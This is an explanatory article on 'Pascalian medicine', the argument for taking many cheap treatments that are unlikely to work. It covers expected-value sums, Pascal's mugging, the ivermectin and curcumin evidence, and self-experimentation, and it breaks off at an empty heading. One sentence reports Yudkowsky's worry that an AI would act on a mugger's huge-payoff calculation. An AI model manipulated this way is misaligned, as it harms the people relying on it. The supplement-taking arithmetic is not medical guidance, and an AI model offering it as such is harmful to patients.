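# Pascalian medicine: whether to take many cheap treatments on weak evidence

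## The question in Scott Alexander's post and what makes it Pascalian

Pascalian medicine means taking treatments that probably do not work but are cheap, seem safe and might bring a large benefit. The term comes from *Pascalian Medicine*, a post that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published in November 2021 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. At the time, vitamins, spices and old drugs for other diseases were circulating as possible COVID-19 remedies, many of them based on small or careless studies. Alexander asked whether a patient who thinks in probabilities has a good reason to follow the usual medical rule of waiting for proof.

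### From two drugs to every disease

Alexander had already reviewed the evidence on two popular COVID treatments, vitamin D and ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms. He was about 75% sure that vitamin D does not work against COVID and about 90% sure that ivermectin does not. Many readers inferred that he must give vitamin D a 25% chance of working and ivermectin a 10% chance. Both are generally safe, and a week's course of the two together costs perhaps $20. For that, the patient gets a chance, well below 50% but not negligible, that the pills prevent a death. Alexandros Marinos, whom Alexander credits, had been calling a similar argument Omura's Wager. One reader objected that "75% sure it fails" may only set a minimum for the chance of failure, in which case vitamin D has at most a 25% chance of working.

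Alexander then extended the argument to curcumin, a compound from the spice turmeric. The website ivmmeta.com, which pools studies of COVID remedies, had posted an analysis of nine curcumin studies that reported large benefits. He guessed that the result was false, because he had come to distrust the site's methods while reviewing ivermectin, and because curcumin has odd chemical properties that make laboratory tests come up positive whatever they are meant to detect. But he didn't have time to go through the nine studies properly, so he had only a vague suspicion, and people who put numbers on their suspicions tend to be overconfident. If he couldn't claim to be 95% sure that curcumin fails, he had to give it at least a 5% chance of working. If a $10 course of a harmless spice has a 5% chance of cutting COVID deaths by 70%, it seems that every hospital should be giving it to patients.

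That reasoning applies equally to zinc, quercetin, melatonin, nigella sativa and hydroxychloroquine, which were on the same website with evidence of about the same quality as curcumin's. Alexander counted around thirty such substances and thought that about twenty were both cheap and safe. The reasoning also extends beyond COVID, since poorly tested supplements exist for depression, colds, flu and diabetes. A patient who accepts the argument once seems bound to accept it again, until they are taking twenty untested supplements for every condition.

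The medical establishment's rule is to take only what is proven, which excludes all twenty. Alexander attributed the other rule, to take all twenty, to Insanity Wolf, a snarling wolf in an internet meme whose advice is always extreme. He was partly serious. Fluvoxamine, an antidepressant, had looked no better than the rest six months earlier, and a large trial had since seemed to show that it worked. Under the first rule, a decision depends only on the strength of the evidence, while under the second it also depends on what the patient stands to gain and lose.

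Alexander's own answer was "I don't know". He thought that using only proven drugs makes sense for a society, partly because of how mass pill-taking would affect costs and patients' trust in medicine. He was less sure that the wolf's rule would fail an individual who can reliably tell which long shots have few side effects. As a rough test of that ability, he noted that ivermectin can set off a fatal brain reaction in people who carry a certain parasitic worm, and suggested that anyone who didn't already know this may not be such an individual. He recommended that none of his readers try the rule on their own. The only person he knew of who took the argument completely seriously was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who used to take 250 supplements a day and later cut down to 100.

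### Expected value, the wager and the mugging

Insanity Wolf's rule rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a treatment works with probability *p*, brings a benefit *B* when it works and costs *C* either way, its expected value is *pB* − *C*, and the rule is to take it if this is positive. Curcumin, at $10 with a 5% chance of working, meets the rule if a working remedy would be worth more than $200 to the patient. Someone worried about dying of COVID would easily value one that highly. The formula shows why a treatment can be worth taking even if it probably doesn't work, but it leaves out side effects, which need a term of their own.

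Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, used this kind of calculation to argue for belief in God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, he apparently gave four such arguments in one section of his *Pensées*, and the third is the one traditionally called Pascal's Wager. A life of faith requires a finite sacrifice, and if God exists, the reward is an eternity of happiness. Pascal wrote in *The Wager* that there is no time to hesitate, because the prize is infinite while the chances of losing are finite in number and "what you stake is finite". Any positive probability that God exists is enough, because infinity multiplied by a small fraction is still infinity. The standard reply is that there are many possible gods, including, in one philosophers' joke, a god who admits only atheists to heaven, so for each god who rewards a given belief,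 another might punish it.

Pascal's mugging creates the same problem with finite numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, described it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents that many threes tall, and 3^^^^3 is too large for any comparison to convey. The stranger is surely lying. But the threat takes only a few words to state, and the number in it can grow far faster than any sensible probability shrinks, so their product outweighs everything else in the calculation. Yudkowsky worried that an AI would do this calculation and act on the result. He was confident that he would not pay, but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain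 why.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer and added numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a magical reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man has the powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is about 100 days, compared with the one day he would give up. Pascal says he has been having doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that none are involved, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

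### Whether the name fits

Alexander's probabilities are far larger than these. His 5% for curcumin is about 500 trillion times the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger. One reader of the post wondered when it becomes unfair to call the approach "Pascalian", given how much larger the probabilities are, but still favoured more expected-value thinking in medicine.

A common response to Pascal's mugging is that some probabilities are too small to care about. The 2015 essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled version of that idea, after setting aside a "bastardized" use of the term "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with low odds and huge stakes. Any objection to taking Alexander's twenty pills has to rest on something other than a probability cut-off. To exclude vitamin D, the cut-off would have to be above 25%, and a doctor who applied it would send home a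 patient with a 10% chance of cancer.

Yudkowsky had made the general point twelve years earlier in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). His example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. An advocate mentions a thousand extra years of life, and someone answers, "Isn't that a form of Pascal's Wager?" The objector sees that the payoff is large enough for the argument to work even at a tiny probability, and concludes that the probability is tiny, which does not follow. Yudkowsky thought the original wager failed because its probability really is minute and because equally minute probabilities offer the opposite payoff for the same act, not because the payoff is large. In a 2013 discussion of the post, even a critic who thought it badly dated granted that nobody should dismiss out of hand a large payoff with a "low (but not tiny)" probability.

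Yudkowsky opened a 2013 comment with "PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS". The dispute was over a calculation that gave a research programme a 7% chance of averting disaster. He replied that sane people act on 7% chances of large payoffs all the time, and that this is why anyone founds an internet company. As a rough lower limit, he said he would not take up a long-term project on odds of 1 in 2,000, though he sometimes avoided doing things because of dangers that unlikely.

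That lower limit is closer to Alexander's case than it first appears, because 5% is the chance that curcumin works at all, and most people who catch COVID survive without it. A reader put the overall fatality rate at about 0.6%. Multiplying that by Alexander's 5% and by the supposed 70% cut in deaths gives a chance of roughly 1 in 4,800 that curcumin saves a particular patient's life. That figure is fairer to quote to a healthy thirty-year-old than 5%, though even the 0.6% fatality rate is much too high for that patient. It is still far larger than one in 10 quadrillion, and people wear seat belts even though the chance that one saves their life on any single drive is much smaller than 1 in 4,800.

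The comparison with Pascal's wager has some force when it comes to opposite payoffs, where a bet could do harm instead of good. One reader complained that Pascal had rigged his list of alternatives by leaving out gods who would take offence at the bet, and that Pascalian medicine leaves out the ways a pill might do harm. But nobody can find out which god is more likely to be offended, whereas millions of people have taken vitamin D and ivermectin, and doctors have some idea of what happens to them. Alexander judged that the very small chance of these substances helping still exceeds the extremely small chance of their killing someone. He may be wrong, but that is a question about pharmacology, which can't be settled by assuming that unknown benefits and harms cancel out.

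Alexander's argument most resembles the mugging in how he arrived at his 5%. When Bostrom's Pascal expresses doubt, the mugger reminds him that "we are all fallible", and later marvels at Pascal's confidence that he can tell a liar from an honest man. Alexander put much the same pressure on himself over curcumin. He was unconvinced by the studies but could not justify being more than 95% sure they were wrong. The same modesty would give a probability like this to anything with a few favourable studies behind it. Alexander saw this danger himself, and illustrated it with a story about an onion farmer with a surplus crop who asks scientist friends to study whether onions cure cancer. But fallibility is also a reason to doubt the expected-value calculation. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his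 own estimates of expected value. Similarly, someone unsure of his scepticism about curcumin has at least as much reason to be unsure of a calculation that leads to every hospital prescribing it.

### Priors that shrink as the stakes grow

Bostrom's Pascal starts with a better defence than the one he ends up with. When the mugger offers him ten times the contents of his wallet, he puts the chance of payment at perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the offer rises to 2,000 times, he says the chance is much lower, because he doubts the mugger has 20,000 livres. As long as his probability falls fast enough as the promise grows, a bigger promise doesn't make the offer worth accepting.

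A reader of Alexander's post tried to build a general rule of this kind and apply it to drugs. The reader proposed that if a claim would bring an amount of good *u* if true, its prior, the probability a person gives it before seeing the evidence, should never exceed 1/*u*. Probability times payoff then can't exceed 1 before any evidence comes in, however large the payoff. But if the prior were exactly proportional to 1/*u*, the probabilities of all possible payoffs would add up to infinity. The reader therefore used a steeper version, in which the prior is proportional to 1/2*ᵘ* and halves with every extra unit of good.

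In the reader's trial run, the drug either does nothing or brings the benefit *u*. A positive study has a 5% chance of occurring if the drug is useless and, the reader assumed, a 95% chance if it works, so a positive result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 19. The 95% does not follow from the 5%, even with only two hypotheses. The reader called the set-up a very extreme assumption, and the trouble that follows does not depend on it. To estimate *u*, the reader took a figure of 1.51 years of healthy life gained by avoiding an infection entirely and supposed that the drug has a 10% chance of preventing symptoms, which makes *u* about 0.15 years. The penalty for a benefit of that size is almost nothing, and the reader ended up about 95% sure that the drug works.

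If the same benefit is counted in days, it comes to about 55, so the prior has to halve 55 times, and after the same positive study the drug's chance of working is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The reader remarked that this would take "particle-physics levels of certainty" to overcome, had no idea how to choose the unit, and asked other readers for a solution. Neither unit gives a usable answer. Counting in years gives an untested drug a prior of nearly one half, which is far too generous, while counting in days gives a prior so low that we would have rejected penicillin.

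According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a "leverage penalty" on high-stakes hypotheses in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, and Yudkowsky objected that it could penalize hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention. That objection seems decisive in medicine. The penalty would lower a drug's estimated chance of working because it treats a deadly disease rather than a cold, but the seriousness of an illness is poor evidence about whether a molecule acts on it. Pascal's first instinct was sounder because it rested on a fact about the mugger, who was unlikely to own 20,000 livres. The medical counterpart would be a fact about drugs, such as how often past candidates with similar studies turned out to cut deaths by 70%. That frequency is the same whether the benefit is measured in years or days.

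## The case for taking cheap treatments that might work

According to a reader on Astral Codex Ten, Derek Lowe, who blogs about medicinal chemistry, observed that someone who keeps saying "that will never work" in a review of new drug candidates will almost certainly be right and definitely be useless. The case for Pascalian medicine starts from a similar thought. Missing a cure is worse for a patient than wasting $10, but counting correct predictions treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

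Omura's Wager is presumably named after Satoshi Ōmura, the Japanese biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2015 for the discovery that led to ivermectin. Alexandros Marinos, who named the argument, is an entrepreneur whom Alexander called a "tireless participant in online ivermectin arguments" in *Response To Alexandros Contra Me On Ivermectin*. Marinos wrote a 21-part rebuttal of Alexander's view that the drug fails against COVID, but the wager doesn't depend on which of them is right, because it requires only a modest chance that the drug works.

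Several readers of the post agreed. One said some people will refuse COVID vaccines whatever they are told, and for them a treatment with a 1% chance of helping is better than nothing. Another said ivermectin is about as safe as a drug can be, since patients have taken billions of doses. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in a March 2022 brief quoted on Econlib, added that old drugs are cheap and already available, so at the start of a pandemic "they are all we have". They opened with a $1 pill that cuts the risk of death by 56%, and said such a drug had existed all along. Taking a pill known to do that would be an easy decision, but it is harder to decide whether to take one that probably does nothing.

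### Fluvoxamine as the long shot that came in

Alexander's best example was fluvoxamine, an antidepressant that went from long shot to apparent success within six months. Its standing changed after a randomized trial, which assigned patients to the drug or a placebo by chance. In *Pascalian Medicine*, Alexander guessed that the drug cut deaths by 30%. Anyone already taking all twenty candidate treatments would have been taking fluvoxamine before that evidence arrived, unlike people who waited for proof.

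If each of the twenty candidates has a 5% chance of working, an average of one will work. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is about 64%. They are probably not independent, because the same kinds of careless study and the same website promoted most of the candidates, so a flaw in those methods would undermine the case for many of them at once. This makes it more likely both that all twenty fail and that several work, but the average number of successes is still one.

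The example is weaker than it looks, though, because Alexander chose it after the result was in, and the 30% figure was shaky even then. A reader who had gone through the trial reported 17 deaths with fluvoxamine and 25 without. The odds of death were 32% lower with the drug, but the margin of error ran from a 64% reduction to a 27% increase. The reader concluded that fluvoxamine probably does little either way, and later trials were less favourable to it. Without fluvoxamine, there is no clear winner among the twenty. That is a reason to doubt the 5% figure, but not to reject the method, which only needs long shots to succeed often enough to make up for the failures.

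### The sum for one patient

How often is often enough depends on the patient. For a treatment meant to prevent death, the sum is:

net value = *p*·*m*·*r*·*V* − *c* − *h*·*V*

Here *p* is the chance that the treatment works, *m* is the patient's risk of dying without it, and *r* is the share of that risk the treatment removes if it works. *V* is the value the patient puts on their life, *c* is the cost of the treatment, and *h* is the chance that it kills them. The formula leaves out the benefit of a shorter illness and the harm of non-fatal side effects.

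*V* describes how people trade money against small risks of death, not the price at which they would agree to die. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death has a *V* of $10 million, close to the figures that US government agencies use.

Suppose that *m* = 0.6%, *r* = 30%, *V* = $10 million and *c* = $20, and assume for now that the treatment never kills anyone. A treatment certain to work would be worth $18,000. At *p* = 5% it would be worth $900, or $880 after subtracting the price of the pills. It breaks even at a *p* of about 0.11%, so it would be worth taking even for a patient who was 99.8% sure it was useless.

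The result is much more sensitive to harm. At *p* = 5%, a risk of death of about 1 in 11,000 cancels the benefit. People have taken billions of doses of ivermectin, which makes a risk that high unlikely, although most were single doses against parasites and COVID patients took the drug for days. Alexander also noted that nobody worries about the unknown dangers of Benadryl or Tylenol, whose benefits are minor.

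For a pill this cheap, the decision depends on whether *p*·*m*·*r* is larger than *h*. *V* hardly matters, because it multiplies the benefit and the danger alike. One reader of the post thought that a treatment 500 times more likely to work than to kill might be attractive, depending on the condition. With the numbers above, 500 is slightly too low, because a treatment that works saves only 0.18% of the patients who take it. Its chance of working has to be about 556 times its chance of killing. In a disease that kills one patient in ten, a ratio of 33 would be enough.

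The case for taking a treatment therefore depends heavily on the patient's own risk. The table changes only *m*, keeping *p* at 5% and the other numbers as above. The last three risks are round numbers chosen to show the range.

| Patient's risk of death (*m*) | Benefit before cost | Break-even *p* | Fatal risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $900 | 0.11% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10%, as in a severe case | $15,000 | 0.007% | 1 in 670 |
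| 0.06%, after a vaccine removes nine-tenths of the risk | $90 | 1.1% | 1 in 140,000 |
| 0.02%, as in a healthy young adult | $30 | 3.3% | 1 in 1 million |

Changing *r* makes less difference. A reply from ivmmeta.com, which Alexander published in *Highlights from the comments on ivermectin*, complained that he seemed "biased against believing any large effect size". But even a perfect remedy would only raise *r* from 30% to 100%, which multiplies the benefit by a little over three, while going from the young adult to the severe case multiplies it by 500.

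As the third row shows, a vaccine had already removed most of the danger for anyone willing to take it, which reduces the benefit of adding a long shot like curcumin. A vaccinated patient who falls ill can use their own lower *m* and decide whether a $90 expected benefit still justifies a $20 course of pills. A reader on Astral Codex Ten argued more broadly that the search for drugs should go on because vaccines don't always work and can't always be delivered. The same calculation does not support taking the pills instead of the vaccine. With these numbers, the vaccine is worth $54,000 to an unvaccinated patient who is going to catch COVID, 60 times as much as the long shot.

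The sum also changes for someone who is healthy and deciding what to keep in the cupboard. If they have a one in ten chance of catching COVID before better evidence arrives, the $900 falls to $90. They also have to count their time, since most people would value twenty afternoons of reading, one for each substance, at far more than the price of the pills.

### Luck-based medicine

COVID is in some ways a poor example for this argument, since most patients recover within weeks whatever they take. Someone with a chronic illness that doctors cannot treat has more to gain from trying cheap treatments, and more time to find out what works. Elizabeth van Nostrand, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, made the case for such patients to try them in *Luck-based medicine* (2022), an essay about her own digestion.

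She had struggled to eat since before she could remember. Pills for low stomach acid had helped in her late twenties, but she still could not eat more than about 50 grams of protein a day, and another decade of seeing doctors did not fix that. In April 2022 she saw a new doctor about a rash that had followed a COVID infection. He guessed that it was an allergy and gave her five antihistamines "of varying legitimacy", with no plan for telling whether any of them worked. None cured the rash, but she was soon eating 50 grams of protein in one sitting, and before long 100 grams a day. When she stopped taking the pills, her old disgust at food began to return. She used her grocery orders to work out when her diet had changed, and settled on boswellia, a plant resin sold as a supplement, as the cause. The improvement returned when she started taking boswellia again, and had lasted as of five months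 after she first took it.

Boswellia worked so well for Van Nostrand that she said she would have paid several years' salary for it. Neither she nor her doctor knew why it worked, though the doctor vaguely mentioned inflammation. Research would not have led her to try it for this problem, and a few years earlier she would have read for five hours and then ignored the doctor's suggestions. She concluded that "sometimes knowledge doesn't work and then you have to optimize for luck".

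A single success is weak evidence of how often this happens, since people who try many supplements without benefit seldom write essays about it. But the search can be worthwhile even if the odds are poor. Suppose a cure is worth $200,000 to a patient and each thing they try has a 1% chance of being one. Each attempt is then worth $2,000 on average, against the price of a bottle and perhaps a couple of bad weeks. The patient would need a hundred attempts on average, which would take nearly four years at two weeks each, but van Nostrand had already spent longer than that seeing doctors.

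One reader of the essay argued that such attempts are worth taking seriously as evidence. Researchers found many important drugs between the 1930s and the 1950s, when they tried candidates on people early. Laboratories can now screen vast numbers of compounds on cells in a dish, but the results are a poor guide to what a compound will do in a person. A patient's report that a pill did something is prone to bias, but may still be a better guide. Curcumin, which had misleading laboratory results, fits this view. However, the argument supports testing treatments in humans generally, including in controlled trials.

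In *Follow up to medical miracle*, Van Nostrand later worried that she had left out several conditions that made her own experiments fairly safe. She can tell which substances need careful checking, and she avoids dangerous combinations automatically. She realized that not everyone does this when a commenter casually suggested adding activated charcoal, which doctors give to poisoning victims and which, to the extent it works at all, acts on medicines as well as poisons. She has a healthy liver, and she is self-employed, so she can manage a few bad days. She also has a way of noticing whether something helps, and stops taking it if it doesn't.

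Another of her conditions concerns the effect on other people, because sellers have little reason to sell things that work if they know that people will try anything once. She therefore doesn't buy the health products she sees advertised on Facebook, even though she thinks their expected value probably justifies the price. She accepts most of the argument, but this concern is close to Alexander's worry about the onion farmer.

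### Telling whether it worked

Van Nostrand's case, unlike the COVID one, meets the condition about noticing what helps. She took five pills at once, but she could stop taking them and feel the difference. Even with twenty, a patient whose symptoms respond within days could drop half at a time and find a single effective pill in about five rounds. After that, they pay for only that pill and run only its risks. Someone who takes twenty for COVID pays for all of them and learns almost nothing from recovering, because about 99.4% of patients would have recovered anyway. A trial would need roughly 25,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a 30% cut in a 0.6% death rate.

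However, feeling a difference is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (2026), van Nostrand talked to Gwern Branwen, a writer who has run randomized experiments on himself, often without knowing whether he had taken the real pill or a placebo. Even though he knew about the placebo effect, he would be convinced that something was working and then find that it had been a placebo day. A year of his records also seemed to show a clear benefit from low-level laser therapy, but the effect went to zero when he started flipping a coin to decide whether to use it. He suspects that his good days had led him to use the laser, and not the other way round.

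Van Nostrand and a handful of people she knew reported "insane gains" from ketone esters, a drink that supplies the body with an alternative fuel. When she ran a small randomized trial with about ten participants, none of them reported a benefit. Perhaps the drink helps only a few people, or it helps nobody and the few were mistaken. Her boswellia result is better evidence than most, because the effect was large, reversed when she stopped and returned when she started again. But she knew what she was taking each time, so it could still have been a placebo effect. If a patient simply wants to feel better, spending $20 a month on a placebo that keeps working does little harm, unless they stop looking for a real treatment or recommend the pill to others.

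Slow effects are even harder to test. Branwen estimated that a month or two of records is enough for a treatment that acts within a day, but that one that takes three days to build up needs around six months. Almost nobody keeps records that long, and a hundred six-month tests in a row would take fifty years. The method therefore suits a patient with frequent symptoms and quick-acting remedies much better than someone hoping to prevent a disease.

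Ray Kurzweil's supplements are an extreme example. He takes them largely in the hope of living longer, and even 100 a day would be worth the trouble if a few of them added some years to his life. Blood tests can show whether a pill changes his cholesterol but not which pills, if any, are lengthening his life, so he has no good way to find the few worth keeping.

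## The case that weak studies barely raise the odds

The objection that troubled Alexander most was about where his 5% came from. In his onion story, farmers arrange cancer studies, many of them sloppy, that come out positive, and he asks whether he can be more than 99% sure that they are wrong. If he can't, onions are safe enough to be worth a try, and soon doctors are giving every cancer patient concentrated onion extract. Then the eggplant and pumpkin farmers want some of the money, and the patient goes from taking twenty pills a day to taking a hundred.

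In *Pascalian Medicine*, Alexander said this made him nervous because it violates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing the evidence. If he knows in advance that the farmers' studies will leave him at 5%, he should be at 5% before anyone runs them. He concluded that he was probably wrong to let a few decent studies raise ivermectin to 5%, and that he should have said 0.1%, 0.01%, or whatever chance he would give a random drug of treating a random disease. But he still had trouble going below 1% when he looked at a stack of favourable studies.

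Under the rule, a study can change people's estimates, but they can't expect beforehand that it will raise or lower them on average. Suppose someone gives onions a 0.1% chance of working and is waiting for a well-run study that has an 80% chance of coming out positive if onions work and a 5% chance if they don't. A positive result would raise their estimate to about 1.6%, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.02%. The negative result is much more likely, so the average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 0.1%.

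Someone who gives a treatment a 0.1% chance of working can expect evidence to raise that to 5% at most one time in fifty. If every substance starts at 0.1%, researchers would have had to test at least 1,500 for all thirty on ivmmeta.com to deserve a 5% chance.

### What readers made of the onions

One reader thought Alexander had given up too quickly. Onion and cabbage farmers don't currently run cancer studies, presumably because they doubt they could convince anyone. If the onion farmers started, they might know something, so the existence of the studies would itself be weak evidence. Alexander's story rules this out by giving the farmers no motive except their surplus. But a patient who finds studies usually doesn't know why anyone ran them, and can reasonably raise their estimate of the odds slightly.

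Another reader argued that many poor studies should eventually count against a treatment. The reader's example was someone who posts a video of a record-breaking squat in their garage, who might have a 20% chance of repeating it in competition. If they post twenty videos and never enter a competition, they are probably faking. Others replied that large trials are expensive and that hardly anyone profits from testing a drug whose patent has expired. That is a good reason not to expect a large trial of curcumin, but it applied less to ivermectin, which several large trials were already testing.

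Alexander's uncertainty about benefits should also apply to harms. If he can't put the chance that daily onion extract cures cancer below 1%, it is hard to see how he can put the chance that it makes cancer worse below 1%.

One reader observed that treatments currently reach 5% through a process that is sometimes reasonable, but that sellers would work much harder to get their products there if patients took everything that did. Another reader answered that this makes now an ideal time to take such treatments, before many people follow the rule. That answer is less convincing because supplement makers have already had reasons to promote weak studies for decades.

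### One positive study, and nine

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a formula for how much a positive study should raise belief in a claim, based on the claim's prior probability, the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) and its false-positive rate. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) points out that the formula is simpler in odds form. A positive study multiplies the prior odds by its power divided by its false-positive rate. That ratio is the Bayes factor, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

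With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result has a Bayes factor of 16, which raises a prior of 0.1% to 1.6%, as in the onion example. Two clean positive studies would raise it to about 20%, and three to about 80%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued more generally that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. They cited a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times were consistently replicated.

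Real studies are rarely this clean. Ioannidis added a term *u* for bias, the share of would-be negative results that researchers end up reporting as positive because of how they design, analyse or present the study. The Bayes factor becomes:

(power + *u* × (1 − power)) / (false-positive rate + *u* × (1 − false-positive rate))

If *u* is 50%, a treatment that works gets a positive study 90% of the time, and a useless one gets it 52.5% of the time. The Bayes factor falls from 16 to about 1.7, so a positive study raises a 0.1% chance that the treatment works to only 0.17%. That is far below 5% but still above the 0.11% at which a harmless $20 pill broke even for an average COVID patient.

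But curcumin had nine positive studies. If they were independent and none were left out, nine factors of about 1.7 multiply to about 128, which raises 0.1% to about 11%. That is more than twice the 5% that Alexander felt pushed into, even assuming that half of all failures were reported as successes. So besides arguing that the studies are biased, a sceptic has to show that they share the same flaws or that other studies failed and went unreported.

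If one flaw lies behind all nine results, they provide little more evidence than one study, and the probability falls back towards 0.17%. Unreported failures would do even more damage, because on these numbers each negative result cuts the odds to about a fifth. Three of them would bring the 11% down to 0.12%, almost where it started. It would take about seventeen studies of a useless treatment to get nine positive ones, so there would be about eight failures that could go unreported without any conspiracy.

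The 50% figure for *u* is a harsh assumption. In a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's model weakens studies so much that even meta-analyses, which pool many of them, provide only modest evidence. They called the argument partly circular. When *u* is 50%, no study can more than double the odds, however many patients it has, which is absurd for a large trial that follows a published plan. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the chance of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his own examples, depending on the type of research. The 50% figure is more reasonable for small studies on a website that promotes treatments.

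Ioannidis also imagined a field in which sixty nutrients have no effect on a certain tumour, but researchers report effects for all of them, with relative risks between 1.2 and 1.4. Those figures would measure only the bias shared across the field. Alexander suspected something similar of research on COVID remedies. He thought any chemical researchers studied in depth would collect about as many positive results as ivermectin had, and he cited the thirty chemicals on ivmmeta.com as evidence.

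### Why promising estimates should shrink

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made a broader case against calculations like Alexander's in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who multiply rough guesses and give to whichever charity has the highest result. His simplest example was a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Almost everyone would trust the second rating more, but someone choosing by the average alone would pick the first.

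The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average, to each beer's real ones. By that formula, the new restaurant would score about 3.97 and the old one about 4.70. Karnofsky wanted donors to do the same with estimates of how much good a charity does, starting from what is typical and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. In his model, typical actions have a value around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 then shrinks to 5 if its error has a standard deviation of 1, and to about 0.1 if the error has a standard deviation of 10.

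Curcumin's supposed 70% cut in deaths is this kind of estimate. Alexander discounted the chance that the effect was real to 5%, but used the full 70% in his calculation. If curcumin does work, its true effect is probably much smaller than reported in nine small studies, so the calculation should use a smaller benefit as well as a lower probability. Karnofsky was also wary of discounts like the 5%, because people tend to choose a round number that seems cautious without asking how unreliable the estimate is.

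The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that Karnofsky was objecting to badly calculated expected values, and had given no reason to stop choosing the option with the highest expected value. Ord already adjusted estimates towards what is typical, but disagreed with Karnofsky about the shape of the prior. Karnofsky's bell curve makes enormous effects almost impossible, so anyone using it would treat any report of one as an error. Medicine has produced a few enormous effects, including antibiotics, which is why Alexander thought the prior for a random drug was higher than most people would guess. A prior that allows for such effects still discounts the claim about curcumin, but by less.

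Choosing among many estimates makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is usually too high. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quoted the size of the effect when all the options are worth nothing. The best-looking of three will seem better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the best-looking of thirty by about two.

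The best-looking of thirty equally uncertain drugs is still the one to try first, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains, but the patient should expect less benefit from it than the studies reported. A patient who takes all twenty cheap candidates avoids picking a favourite, but researchers and websites have already selected those twenty from everything they might have promoted.

One reader of Alexander's post suggested a check that doesn't use bell curves. Suppose 10,000 chemicals might plausibly treat cancer, and past experience suggests that about ten do. If sellers can make every one of them look 5% likely to work, those probabilities imply 500 cures, so 5% must be too high. If only 400 chemicals reach 5% and the rest look hopeless, they imply twenty cures, which is close enough to ten that the reader would consider taking all 400, after thinking long and hard. The check requires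 knowing how many treatments usually work and counting the candidates that nobody hears about.

### What was wrong with the ivermectin studies

Alexander's argument with Alexandros Marinos over ivermectin shows how hard it is to demonstrate that studies share flaws or that failed ones are missing. In 2021 Alexander reviewed 29 studies, rejected 13 himself and dropped five more that the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz distrusted. The remaining studies still tended to favour the drug.

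Marinos then found serious errors in the review, and Alexander conceded them on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had said that an Israeli study buried a negative main result, but the result was positive and reported in the abstract. He had also pooled the studies with the wrong statistical test. The right test lowered the p-value (the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if the drug did nothing) from 0.15 to 0.03. With another choice of outcomes, the p-value fell from 0.04 to below 0.0001. Alexander therefore needed a better explanation for the results than chance.

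Alexander's original explanation was parasitic worms. Doctors often give COVID patients steroids, which can allow a worm called *Strongyloides* to multiply and kill the patient. Ivermectin kills the worm, so it could save lives in a trial in the tropics without affecting the virus. Marinos replied that the worms usually take weeks to kill someone, longer than most of the trials followed patients on steroids, and that doctors would have noticed. Alexander lowered his confidence that worms had significantly affected some of the trials from 50% to about 35%.

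He gave more weight to publication bias, because the small studies reported bigger benefits than the large ones, as happens when researchers publish small studies only if the results are exciting. Marinos pointed out that differences between the studies could produce the same pattern, and that ivmmeta.com also collects unpublished papers. But a team with a dull result may never write it up. Avi Bitterman, the doctor who proposed the worm theory, told Alexander he knew of institutions that might not publish even a hundred-patient trial if its results were boring.

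Other studies were also flawed. An Australian study compared 600 treated patients with an outside group in which 11.5% had gone to hospital, roughly ten times the rate Alexander would have expected. That high rate could explain the study's entire reported 90% reduction. He thought he had reasonable explanations for about 26 of the 29 studies. One of the others still puzzled him, because it would take around a thousand hidden studies to produce its result by chance.

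Marinos criticized TOGETHER, a large Brazilian trial that found no clear benefit from ivermectin. In the comments on George3d6's *Ivermectin* (2022), he argued that the placebo patients had not all joined at the same time as the others, so ivermectin went to sicker patients and fluvoxamine to healthier ones. He also thought the dose was too low, and noted that Brazilians could buy ivermectin without a prescription, so some of the placebo group may have taken it. These are reasonable questions about TOGETHER, but they apply less to the later American trials, which also found no benefit.

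The two men never agreed. Alexander became 95% confident that ivermectin has no clinically significant effect on COVID. Marinos said he would bet at even odds that a trial of 10,000 high-risk patients, run by people he trusted, would find at least a 10% drop in deaths.

### What the large trials found

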